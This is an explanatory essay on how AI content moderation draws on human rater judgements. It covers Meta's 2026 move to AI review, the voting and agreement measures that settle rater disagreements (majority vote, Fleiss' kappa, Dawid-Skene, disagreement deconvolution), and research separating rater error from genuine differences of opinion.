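# How conflicting human judgements are collected, reconciled and built into AI content moderation

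## What does an AI moderation system learn from people, and why does their disagreement matter?

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments, images and chatbot messages a service removes, labels, shows to fewer people or leaves alone. Large platforms carry far more material than people could read, so they use moderation models, which are classifiers or language models that assess whether an item breaks a rule or is harmful. These models get their standards from people. Some people write the policy, the rules on what the service allows. Others, called raters (also annotators or labellers), mark examples as violating or acceptable, and engineers use these labels to train or test the model. Raters often give the same post different labels. On satire, hate speech or a reclaimed slur, they may still disagree after everyone has read the post carefully, but the company has to decide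 whether to take it down.

In 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began moving much of its content review from human reviewers to AI. On 19 March Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) named Accenture as one of those vendors and said the new tools were built on large language models. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. While that title refers to 90% of staff, The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, a summary of Financial Times reporting, gives a narrower target of over 90% of human review requests for some types of content by the end of the year.

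Meta says that in its latest tests the new systems made on average 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more actual violations. But Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts they should leave up, and that users now find it harder to get a mistake fixed (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta denies that its moderation is dysfunctional.

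Both accounts could be accurate, because an average over all enforcement can hide a weakness in one part of it. Meta's published early results included a system that caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Detecting solicitation is a very different task from deciding whether a slur is an insult or a joke among friends.

A more basic difficulty with the 13% is that counting mistakes requires a right answer for every test item, and a contested case (an item on which careful raters or moderators still disagree) has no agreed answer. Meta's statement, as Harrison Dupré quotes it, gives neither the underlying error rates nor who set the answers. Other Meta documents describe its usual practice. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares a new system's decisions with those of its "most experienced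 reviewers" before deployment. Meta's *Precision* explains a separate statistic, the share of removals and other actions that were correct. To measure it, people relabel a sample, sometimes with two people per item and a third to break any tie. Under that method, a model's decision counts as a mistake if it matches the outvoted reviewer's, however good that reviewer's reasons. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June, so by the company's own count roughly one action in eleven or twelve was wrong.

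Raters' answers also change with their training and workflows. In the last quarter of 2025, the estimated prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to new reviewer training and workflows, which changed how people labelled the samples.

### From the written rule to the appeal

Human judgement enters a moderation system at several points, and each has its own way of settling a conflict.

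Company specialists first write the policy, usually after consulting outsiders. When they disagree, the question goes to more senior staff or stays unresolved. Meta's rule on the Arabic word "shaheed" is an example. The company read the word as "martyr", and therefore as praise, whenever a post applied it to someone on its list of dangerous individuals, although the word has other meanings and people also use it in news reports and neutral commentary. Engadget's *The Oversight Board weighs in on Meta’s most-moderated word* reports that attempts to revise the rule inside Meta stalled, and that the company then took the question to the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that reviews its decisions and can overrule it on individual posts.

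Raters, who may be a platform's own moderators, contractors or crowd workers, then apply the policy to examples. TSPA, the professional association for people who do this work, considers trained moderators the most reliable source of labels because they know the policy best. It considers user reports less reliable, partly because people file false ones to harass others. According to its guide, even the best-informed raters meet edge cases, where their own experience and perspective affect the label. When labels are unreliable, companies may decide them by vote.

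At the training step, engineers decide which human judgements reach the model. Facebook (2021), as Meta was then called, told the Oversight Board that its reviewers worked through a series of guiding questions, and that their answers both determined what happened to the post and trained the automated systems. Reviewers also had extra guidance, with details and examples meant to reduce subjectivity, which did not feed the systems directly. The company had mislaid one piece of this guidance, on dangerous individuals and organisations. The Board wanted it to check whether the resulting mistakes had entered the training data, but Facebook declined because the guidance had never been part of the guiding questions. The mistakes could still have entered indirectly, since reviewers who lacked the guidance could well have answered the questions differently, and the model learned from their answers.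 A company can now also give a language model the written policy and ask it to judge each item, although The Decoder reports that Meta's language models also learn from reviewers' past decisions.

The trained model gives each new item a score, typically between 0 and 1, that represents its confidence that the item is, say, hate speech. Scoring involves no new human judgement, but people must choose the threshold, the score above which the system acts. In TSPA's example, the system removes anything above 0.99 automatically and queues anything between 0.8 and 0.99 for a person to review. Whoever sets these thresholds decides how many acceptable posts the service will wrongly remove to catch one more bad one. When Meta raised its thresholds in January 2025, people who would have chosen a different balance had no vote. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the change a trade-off, and in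 the statement reproduced in Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid*, he accepts catching "less bad stuff" in return for fewer wrongful removals.

Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is hateful or graphic, and a separate system that determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a reviewer. Meta's staff design the second system, so they set the action in advance according to how serious they consider each kind of violation.

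Some items then go to human review. Meta's *How review teams work* describes reviewers who each take posts from a queue, with harder posts matched to reviewers who have the relevant language or subject expertise. Reviewers can escalate a post to policy specialists, but otherwise one person's judgement normally decides. That person may have little information. In one Instagram case, the Oversight Board found that software had flagged a single image from a series, and the reviewer who judged it a violation could see only that image. Some user reports never reach a person, because Meta's technology settles those it can analyse. *Factors That Matter* (Mahlow, 2026), a review of research on moderation that combines people and machines, identifies 14 factors that influence whether human involvement is meaningful.

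The last stage is the appeal, where a later judgement replaces an earlier one. The digital-rights group EFF wants human moderators to decide all appeals promptly. Meta has stated a narrower commitment, that people make the final decision when someone appeals against an account being disabled.

### Three votes to two

In November 2021 an Instagram account about queer life in the Arab world posted pictures of Arabic words that people use to insult effeminate men, with a caption saying it aimed to reclaim them. Five moderators, all fluent in Arabic, reviewed the post one after another. The first took no action and the second removed it. After an appeal a third restored it, a fourth removed it following a new report, and a fifth upheld the removal. Three chose removal and two did not, although the first moderator was handling a report of nudity and may not have considered the slurs.

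Meta's specialists later concluded that the post broke no rule, and the Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) called the removal a clear error because the policy made an exception for slurs used in an empowering way. The three reviewers who outnumbered the other two were therefore wrong under the rule they were applying. Meta could not explain their mistake because it did not ask reviewers to record their reasons. It restored the post only because an employee happened to notice it.

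The usual way to reconcile raters' judgements in training data is by majority vote, which keeps the label that most raters chose for an item and discards the rest. Suppose five raters read a post containing a slur and three say "remove". The training file then records only "remove", just as it would if all five had agreed. It doesn't show who the two dissenters were, which matters if they were the only raters from the group that the slur targets. Over 100 such posts, this method discards 200 of 500 judgements, and if the same two raters are outvoted every time, the model learns nothing from them.

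A panel of five is also an unreliable guide to what a larger population thinks. If 60% of a large pool of raters would remove a post, and a company draws five of them at random, a majority of the five will vote to keep it about 32% of the time. A second panel drawn from the same pool could reverse the label even if the post, the policy and everyone's opinions stayed the same.

Losing the disagreement also affects which posts the system removes. If three of five raters want a post removed, a model that learned the majority labels perfectly would score it close to 1, and under TSPA's example numbers the system would delete it. A model trained to predict the share of raters who favour removal would score the same post 0.6, below the 0.8 threshold, so it would stay up. Neither version would send the post to a human reviewer, even though the raters were closely divided.

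### Measuring agreement

Votes settle single items. To describe how far raters agree across a whole dataset, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, which the biostatistician Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971. Simple percentage agreement flatters the raters when most posts are harmless, because people who say "acceptable" nearly every time will match each other often without reading anything. Kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

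κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of rater pairs who gave the same label, averaged over items. Five raters form ten pairs. When they split three to two, four of the ten pairs agree, so the item scores 0.4. A four-to-one split scores 0.6, and a unanimous item scores 1.

In an example with 100 posts, the five raters unanimously accept 40, unanimously reject 10, and split four to one in favour of accepting the other 50. Observed agreement is then (50 × 1 + 50 × 0.6) / 100, or 0.80. Of the 500 labels, 80% are "acceptable" and 20% are "violating", so two labels drawn at random would match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

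A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Raters who agree 80% of the time here have a kappa of 0.375, little more than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. On a widely used scale from 1977, 0.375 counts as "fair", but the scale's cut-offs are based on the opinion of the two people who proposed it. Kappa also depends heavily on the balance of labels. If the labels had split 50/50, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. Comparing kappas between a dataset with a lot of abuse and one with very little is therefore risky.

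A majority vote would label 90 of these 100 posts acceptable and 10 violating, leaving no record of the dissent on half of them. Kappa reflects the dissent but doesn't show who dissented or why. One rater might have cast all 50 dissenting votes, either through carelessness or because of a consistent and well-founded view of what is harmful, or each of the five might have cast ten. Kappa is 0.375 in every case. Other evidence is needed to establish how much people disagree about harmful content and how much of that disagreement is error.

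### Whose disagreement, and what to do with it

Raters are a small part of the public that moderation affects. The stakeholders, meaning everyone with a claim on the outcome, include the people who post, the people who read, the groups that abusive posts target, the moderators, the platforms and the regulators. Their interests can conflict even over a single post. The account holder in the Instagram case wanted to take the force out of the insults, but organisations that the Board consulted pointed out that some audiences may still hear a reclaimed word as a slur, whatever the speaker intends. For EFF, the main benefit of automation is sparing moderators horrific material, which many review for low pay and with great harm to their mental health. Regulators can use the law to favour some interests over others. Germany's NetzDG statute of 2017 required platforms to delete "obviously illegal"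 content within 24 hours of a report. TSPA notes that this made it risky to let software approve a reported post.

The platform has a stake in moderation disputes and also runs the process that settles them. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held design workshops with 33 practitioners from technology companies and civil society. The study found structural conflicts between corporate incentives and the public interest, and that underinvestment in safety and exploitative labour were among the causes of failure. A company that chooses the raters, the voting rule and the threshold can settle a dispute in its own favour without outsiders noticing.

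Dealing with disagreement more deliberately involves three tasks. The first is to collect it, which means choosing whom to ask and what to ask them, and keeping the individual answers. Meta had five judgements on the Instagram post but none of the reasons behind them. The second is to reconcile the answers, since the post must either stay or go. Majority vote is only one of the available rules. The third is to show how the decision was made, in enough detail for an outsider to check it. The Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, asked for something of this kind within days of Meta's March announcement. *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* urged the company to publish its test results and demonstrate how the models perform across different cultures and conflict zones.

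## How much do people disagree about harmful content, and how much of that is error?

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues asked 17,280 people in the United States how toxic they found comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and showed them comments in batches of 20. Each of the 107,620 comments received five ratings on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". On 85% of the comments, at least one rater differed from the others.

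That figure includes comments with even the smallest difference, such as one rating of "slightly toxic" and four of "not at all toxic". To measure the size of the differences, the researchers numbered the grades from 0 to 4 and calculated the variance of each comment's ratings. The median was 0.8, which is what four ratings of "not at all toxic" and one of "moderately toxic" would give. Only about 7.5% of comments had a serious split, with a variance of 3 or more, which is roughly what three ratings of "not at all toxic", one of "moderately toxic" and one of "extremely toxic" would give.

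When all five raters agreed, they nearly always agreed that a comment was harmless. They hardly ever all chose the same grade of toxicity for a comment they objected to. About 53% of comments had a median rating of "not at all toxic", and raters were unanimous on 28% of those, or 15% of the dataset.

Raters agreed even less about how a comment was toxic. They could mark it as an insult, profanity, an identity attack, a threat or sexual harassment. When all five raters considered a comment toxic, they chose identical categories only 0.4% of the time, and the median Fleiss' kappa for the categories was 0.10. This matters to a company whose policy has separate rules and penalties for threats and for hate speech. Participants also did not always want toxic comments removed. Thirty percent would not have removed any comment, including some who had rated at least one "extremely toxic".

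The 85% comes from a set of comments weighted towards borderline material, and people would probably disagree much less about comments in an ordinary feed. Kumar and colleagues scored about 549,000 comments with Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. In a pilot, people rated 80 comments from each tenth of the score range. They agreed 90% of the time on the lowest-scoring comments but only about 65% of the time on those scoring 0.5–0.6 or 0.7–0.8. The researchers then drew half of the final dataset from comments scoring between 0.5 and 0.8, and only 5% from the lowest tenth of the range.

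Another pilot tested how many ratings a comment needs. Ten people rated each of 200 comments, and the researchers tracked how quickly the share choosing "moderately toxic" or worse came within 10% of the final ten-person figure. After two ratings, 37% of comments had converged, and after five, 78% had. Further ratings added little for their cost, so the team chose five, although more than a fifth of comments had not converged by then. The test also made small panels look more reliable than they are, because the first five ratings make up half of the ten they are compared with.

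### Who gives harsher ratings

With the other recorded traits held constant, the odds that LGBTQ+ participants rated a random comment as "moderately toxic" or worse were 1.64 times those of other participants. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so this does not mean 64% more of these ratings. If other participants gave 30% of comments such a rating, LGBTQ+ participants would give it to about 41%.

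The largest ratio, 1.84, was for people for whom religion was very important, compared with those for whom it was not. Past targets of toxic content also gave harsher ratings (1.48), while people who had witnessed it gave milder ones (0.78), possibly because they had become used to it. Kumar and colleagues asked about these experiences after the rating task, so the comments may have influenced the answers. Gender made no significant difference. These ratios measure how readily a group objects, but not which comments it objects to.

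*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent study of requests to AI systems. In it, 100 people in the United States rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). The researchers, like Kumar's team, chose mostly borderline prompts, from variants that a language model had written at 11 levels of harm. One prompt that divided the raters asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents, a question that could come from a researcher or from someone in danger.

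People with more experience of online toxicity and heavier users of social media gave higher harm ratings. Men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. The finding on past experience fits the 2021 survey, at least for people who had been targets, but the findings on education and religion don't. In 2021 an advanced degree raised the odds of a "toxic" rating, and religion had the strongest effect. In the newer study neither religion nor sexual orientation was a significant predictor on its own. The studies used different material, and a sample of 100 contains few people from any small group, so both could be right about what they measured. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a rule from one task, such as "religious raters are stricter", holds in another.

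Raters' demographic and psychological traits also explained only about 2% of the variance in ratings, or 7% once the model included combinations of traits. Features of the prompt, such as whether it involved crime or harm to a child, explained 27%. Li and colleagues point out that the design limits how much traits can explain, because most of the variation is between prompts. Even so, a company that balances its raters by age, gender and politics can't assume it has captured most of the ways they differ.

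Each person rated each prompt only once, so the ratings alone can't separate a settled view from a passing mood. Indirect evidence suggests that a good part of the difference between people is settled. The researchers gave GPT-5 a person's ratings of 100 prompts and asked it to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 26 when it was given the group's average ratings instead. If individual differences were only random slips, a person's own ratings would not have improved the predictions.

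### The text, the task and the rater

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, groups the sources of disagreement by whether they lie in the text, the task or the rater.

Raters may disagree because a text is ambiguous or because they lack the context to understand it, like the Instagram reviewer who could see only one image from a series. The task can also cause disagreement, through vague instructions, tiredness or the order in which items appear. People differ more on fine-grained ratings than on a yes-or-no question, which probably accounts for some of the 85% in the 2021 survey. New reviewer training, another task factor, apparently raised Meta's estimate of nudity on Instagram. Raters also differ in their personal values, group identity and lived experience, and they may be careless or tempted to rush through paid work.

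These sources interact. Annotators may find it easy to say whether a post quoting a song lyric contains a slur, but hard to say whether the post is hateful. Xu and Jurgens also separate systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation, which it could not.

*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) divides disagreement about toxicity into two kinds. Reducible disagreement shrinks as raters get more context, expertise or time. The rest comes from different beliefs about what is acceptable, and more information does not reduce it. Some reducible disagreement arises when raters outside the United States pose as Americans to get better-paid work and then misunderstand American expressions. A company could test for reducible disagreement by showing raters the whole conversation and asking them to rate the content again.

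*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) did show raters the conversation. Its test set holds just under 3,000 comments from Reddit threads in six languages, and three fluent speakers of the language annotated each comment. Agreement on whether a comment might be toxic (Fleiss' kappa) still averaged only 0.42, ranging from 0.32 in German and Dutch to 0.60 in Turkish.

The team then examined disagreements one by one in 47 English comments. The raters had already agreed that these comments implied something toxic, but they often described the implication differently. They went back over their answers and classified the cause of each difference. On the question of what type of claim a comment made, they had agreed from the start on 38% of comments. The other 62% broke down as follows:

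- On 11%, at least one rater had simply made a mistake.
- On 23%, the answers were different but compatible. One comment about the earthquakes in Turkey both mentioned harm to Muslim Turks and criticised President Erdogan, and raters had picked different parts as the main point.
- On 15%, raters read the comment differently but accepted the other reading as valid.
- On 13%, some of the difference fitted none of these explanations, usually because a rater rejected another's reading outright.

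Mistakes therefore explained less than a fifth of the differences on this question. The sample was small, and the raters judged their own disputes after seeing each other's answers, which may have made them charitable. Because they had already agreed that the comments were toxic, the exercise can't explain why people disagree about toxicity itself.

Errors can be hard to distinguish from honest differences. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four raters labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other, explained their choices, and then judged whether their own and each other's explanations were valid. This exposed many errors that had looked like ordinary variation. The error rate may not apply to moderation, which is a different task, but the method could if raters give reasons for their labels.

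### Raters who contradict themselves

A simpler check is to ask the same person twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowd workers label 50 comments as offensive or not, then label them again two weeks later. The researchers had chosen comments that divided earlier raters. The workers gave the same answer both times in 74.4% of cases. Across this and three other language tasks, the overall figure was 74.2%, and the most consistent rater reached 81.5%.

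Two different people rating the same comments agreed 68.3% of the time, only six points less than one person agreed with themselves. Much of the apparent disagreement between people on hard comments may therefore come from individuals changing their answers. This is a rough estimate, based on 16 raters and 50 comments, and some of the changes may be due to inattention. Few researchers check whether raters agree with themselves. The team searched an archive of over 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported it.

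Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that the two measurements together would show why people disagreed. People who disagree with each other but are each consistent probably hold different opinions, while if they are also inconsistent, the text may be ambiguous or the labelling poor. On this basis, 18% of the comments in the offensiveness task were matters of opinion and 30% were ambiguous or badly labelled. To test the scheme, two language researchers sorted the items by hand into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. Their sorting did not match the measurements, and they also agreed poorly with each other, with a kappa of 0.26 on the offensiveness task, so the scheme remains unproven.

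### Separating steady opinions from slips

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) use repeated questions to estimate how people would have voted without slips. They then measure how many people would agree with a model's decisions. They don't try to explain why a particular comment divides people.

The method relies on the idea of a primary label, which is the label a rater would give most often if asked about the same item many times, while paying attention and with no memory of earlier answers. Any other answer is non-primary, whether it comes from a misclick, a misreading or a brief change of mind. The flip probability, f, is the chance that a given answer is not the rater's primary label.

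Nobody can observe a flip directly, but repeated questions allow an estimate. On a yes-or-no question, a rater who answers twice contradicts themselves when exactly one of the two answers is a flip. If r is the rate of self-contradiction, then

r = 2f(1 − f), and therefore f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

In the two-week study, raters contradicted themselves 25.6% of the time on offensive comments, which would imply a flip probability of about 15% per answer. The flip probability is lower than the contradiction rate because a rater who answers twice has two chances to make a mistake.

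Gordon and colleagues applied this to a Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million comments, most with four to ten raters each. It included about 100,000 repeated ratings, but too few per comment to estimate a separate flip probability for each one, so they grouped comments by how divided the raters were, assuming that people waver more over contested cases. In the group where 55–60% of raters had chosen one label, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a flip probability of 17.6%. The average over the whole dataset was 12.2%.

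The next step is to correct the votes. Here is a simplified example, in which every rater has a 10% chance of flipping on every comment. Suppose 800 people rate a comment, and the primary label is "toxic" for 300 of them and "not toxic" for 500. On average, 30 of the 300 will slip and answer "not toxic", while 50 of the 500 will slip the other way. The tally shows 320 votes for "toxic", or 40%, although the true share is 37.5%. To work backwards from the tally:

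true share = (observed share − f) / (1 − 2f) = (0.40 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.375

Slips in opposite directions largely cancel out, so the correction is small and the comment remains contested. If only 10% of the votes were "toxic", the formula would give (0.10 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0. Slips alone would produce that many "toxic" votes even if all 800 people thought the comment harmless.

Unlike the simple formula, the paper's own estimator can handle more than two labels, and its flip probability depends on how divided the raters were. If the observed share of a label is lower than slips alone would produce, the estimator gives a negative number, which the researchers replace with zero. They also discard a portion of the labels as non-primary. In their worked example, six of ten raters call a comment toxic and the flip probability is 17.6%. The estimator gives 54% "toxic", 28% "not toxic" and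 18% to discard. About 65% of the remaining labels are "toxic", which matches the simple formula's result for the same flip probability.

This kind of correction can remove real minority views. If one rater in ten objects to a comment, the objection may be a slip, or that rater may be the only one who belongs to the group under attack and would object every time. The method can't distinguish the two cases because it applies the same flip probability to everyone who rated comments in a group. For datasets without repeated questions, the researchers estimate flips by predicting each rater's answers from those of similar raters, which they acknowledge works poorly for a person whose views are steady but unlike anyone else's.

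### Scoring a model against every rater

The last step is to test a model. An ordinary test compares each decision with the majority label. Gordon and colleagues instead draw ten labels per comment from the corrected distribution and compare the model's decision with each of them. In the simplified example, a model that leaves both comments up scores 100% on the ordinary test because it agrees with the majority both times. Its decisions match the primary labels of 62.5% of people on the first comment and everyone on the second, an average of about 81%.

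For toxicity, the researchers report ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows, for every score threshold, what share of toxic comments a model catches and what share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. The area under it equals the probability that the model gives a random toxic comment a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

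The best published model for the Jigsaw task at the time scored 0.95 on the ordinary test. The researchers then considered an oracle, a hypothetical model that always predicts the majority label and so scores 1.0 on that test. Against individual primary labels, even the oracle scored only 0.73. A model they trained scored 0.973 on the ordinary test and 0.726 against primary labels. Predicting the majority label better could have raised the second score by almost nothing, and the same limit would apply to a much stronger model today. The 0.73 limit is for models that answer only yes or no. A model that scored comments by the share of people who object could rank them better, although someone would still have to choose a threshold.

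The oracle matched only 49% of the primary labels that called a comment toxic (a recall of 0.49). So about half of the steady judgements of "toxic" came from people the majority had outvoted. Kumar and colleagues found a similar gap in Perspective, a deployed classifier. When it rated a comment 90% likely to be toxic, only half of their participants agreed.

The oracle's scores also give a rough answer to how much disagreement is error. The researchers tested it against the raw labels, slips included, and against the corrected ones:

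| Task | Measure | Oracle against raw labels | Oracle against primary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | ROC AUC | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Meaning of an ambiguous word | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Objects in photographs | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |

The method attributes the gap between the third and fourth columns to slips, and the fourth column's remaining distance from a perfect score to steady disagreement. On this reading, slips explain about an eighth of the oracle's shortfall on toxic comments, about a quarter on credibility and almost none on adult content. Most of the disagreement on these three tasks would then be real.

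These shares depend heavily on the flip probability. When the researchers estimated it for toxic comments from similar raters instead of repeated questions, the oracle's score rose to 0.81, and slips explained over a third of the loss. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies in which people became less consistent as the time between repeated questions grew, so quick repeats may make raters look more consistent than they are. Gordon and colleagues tested their correction on 577 comments that some people had rated at least three times, taking each person's most frequent answer as the primary label. It closed about 36% of the gap between the uncorrected ROC AUC and the value calculated from those answers.

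### When there is one right answer

The deconvolution lets a comment have a different correct label for each rater. A much older method assumes that every item has one unobserved true label and that all disagreement is error. Dawid and Skene developed it for medical records in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). If several doctors take the same patient's history and write down different things, it is reasonable to assume that some of them are wrong.

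The method estimates the true label of each item, how common each label is, and each rater's error rates. A rater has a separate error rate for each true label, so the model can represent someone who rarely misses toxic comments but often flags harmless ones. The calculation can start from the majority labels. It estimates how often each rater departs from them, reweights the votes accordingly, revises the labels, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

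Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which the majority is probably wrong. Suppose 20% of items belong to category A and 80% to category B. Two raters label an item A and a third labels it B. The first two are prone to false alarms, and call B items A 40% and 30% of the time. The third calls an A item B only 10% of the time. The model multiplies how common each category is by the probability of these three votes:

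A: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0098

B: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 ≈ 0.0768

The probability that the item is really A is 0.0098 / (0.0098 + 0.0768), or about 11%, despite the two votes for A. The same calculation also handles spam, because a rater whose answers have no connection to the items has no effect on the result.

Assuming one true label is reasonable when a fact settles the question, such as whether a post contains a phone number. It can also be reasonable when a written rule is clear enough that careful people would reach the same answer. Many rules are not that clear. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which a Reddit forum's own moderators disagreed on 29% of removed posts.

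The assumption can do harm when the raters are judging hate speech. Suppose a sixth of them are LGBTQ+, about the proportion in the 2021 survey, and recognise insults that others miss. Since most raters see nothing wrong, the model will tend to classify those comments as harmless and the LGBTQ+ raters as prone to false alarms. It will then give their "toxic" votes less weight, including on the comments they understand best.

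*NUTMEG* (Ivey et al., 2025) relaxes the assumption by allowing different groups of raters to have different true labels. The model still estimates how competent each rater is, so it can discount spam without treating a whole group's view as error. In tests on artificial and real data, it recovered the separate group labels and reduced the effect of spam. But it can preserve only differences between the groups it is given, and in the study of AI prompts, personal traits explained very little of the variation.

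The deconvolution has the opposite weakness, because it counts a rater's steady primary label as a legitimate opinion even when the rater is misreading a reclaimed slur the same way every time. That is acceptable if a company wants to know how people react to a post, but it is a poor guide to whether the post breaks a rule. The three Instagram reviewers who removed the post about Arabic slurs were wrong under Meta's policy, and they would still have been wrong if each had repeated the decision.

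## Who should be asked, and should they give their own opinion or apply a rule?

Whether people find a post hateful and whether it breaks a rule are separate questions, and a company has to choose which to ask its raters. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) named the two options descriptive and prescriptive labelling. In descriptive labelling, the company asks raters for their own opinion of an item, while in prescriptive labelling it asks them to set that opinion aside and apply a written rule.

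A company can use descriptive labels as a detailed survey to find which items are contested and where its policy conflicts with the views of the people subject to it. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of eight countries in which views on sexually explicit language varied widely, while people everywhere considered support for mass murder or human trafficking very harmful. Anyone writing a single global policy would want to know about such differences before starting. Descriptive labels also make it possible to estimate how many users would accept a model's decision, which prescriptive labels can't do because raters keep their own opinions out of them.

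The case for prescriptive labelling starts from a platform's promise to judge posts by its published policy. A model trained on raters' opinions would instead enforce an unwritten standard that would shift with every new group of raters. People can read a written rule and challenge it. Disagreement between raters is also easier to act on, because either a rater has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and the company can fix both. With descriptive labels, the same disagreement might be a sincere difference of opinion or a misclick.

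Good guidelines take a lot of work, though. The guidelines a whistleblower leaked from Facebook in 2021 ran to 300 pages, and raters need training and time to use anything that long. Someone also has to decide whose view a rule will express, and can easily leave out the people the rule affects most.

Röttger and colleagues mainly criticise datasets that neither survey raters' opinions properly nor get raters to apply a rule consistently. They found two among the 11 datasets of hate speech and other abuse they reviewed. One gave raters 11 detailed criteria, but these included whether a tweet used a "problematic" hashtag, which left each rater to decide what was problematic.

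### What detailed guidelines change

To compare the approaches, the researchers had 60 people in the UK label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. They assigned the raters at random to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
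| Detailed guidelines | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Full criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | Same as the guidelines group | One-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Two raters from the opinion group would differ on about 26% of the tweets, and two from the guidelines group on about 6%. The third group answered the same question as the guidelines group but had only a one-sentence definition to go by. Its members agreed no better than people giving personal opinions, and they disagreed about largely the same tweets. This suggests that the detail in the guidelines made most of the difference. Asking whether a post meets the criteria for hate speech evidently does little to increase agreement unless the criteria are detailed enough to settle hard cases. However, the researchers told only the guidelines group to be objective, which may account for part of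 its higher agreement.

An earlier panel of three raters had split two to one on all 200 tweets, so agreement on ordinary posts would probably be higher in every group. The experiment is small, but the difference between 0.20 and 0.78 is far too large to be due to chance.

A kappa of 0.78 means that 20 people applied the rule in much the same way, not that the rule is a good one. Raters could have followed Meta's old rule on "shaheed" almost unanimously and still removed news reports along with the praise. *xList-Hate* (2026) points out that legal, institutional and academic definitions of hate speech differ in what they cover and how severe the speech must be. Two teams using different definitions could each reach 0.78 and still disagree about hundreds of posts.

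High agreement among raters does not show that the people affected accept the rule, because nobody has asked them. Teams can raise agreement by coaching raters. For *X-MuTeST* (2026), a multilingual hate speech dataset, raters marked the words that made a post hateful, and they agreed more after extra guidance sessions and another round of labelling. They may have come to understand the task better or learned to reproduce the research team's own reading.

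Guidelines never cover every case, so raters sometimes have to use their own judgement. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend a diverse group of raters even for prescriptive labelling.

### Spotting a feature and finding a violation

Many policies seem reducible to factual questions. If a rule forbids obscene language, raters could report whether a comment contains any, and software could decide whether the comment breaks the rule. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether this gives the same answer as asking people if the rule has been broken.

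They wrote four simple rules, for office clothing, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments on a forum. Each rule banned three features. A forum comment, for instance, could not contain negative remarks about sensitive characteristics such as race or religion, threaten anyone or use obscene language. The researchers collected 2,000 items per setting and obtained 20 answers per item from each of two groups. One group never saw the rule and reported only whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. The other group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified the answer. (The paper calls the first group's labels "descriptive", although these people were identifying features and not giving an overall opinion.)

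In all four settings, people who reported features produced more violations than people who knew the rule. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and forum comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Part of the gap could arise because three questions give a rater three chances to say "yes" by mistake. But for 11 of the 12 features, people who knew the rule were also less likely to report the feature itself. They were apparently less likely to call a comment obscene when they knew this would count against it.

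Only 3.5% of forum comments, the case closest to moderation, individually showed a statistically significant difference, against 37.8% of meals. With 20 answers on each side, only a large difference would be significant, so smaller ones went uncounted. Another group reported features after being told the purpose, which for comments was to judge whether they were "respectful". This extra context did not remove the difference, and the share of comments with a significant one rose from about 4% to 10%.

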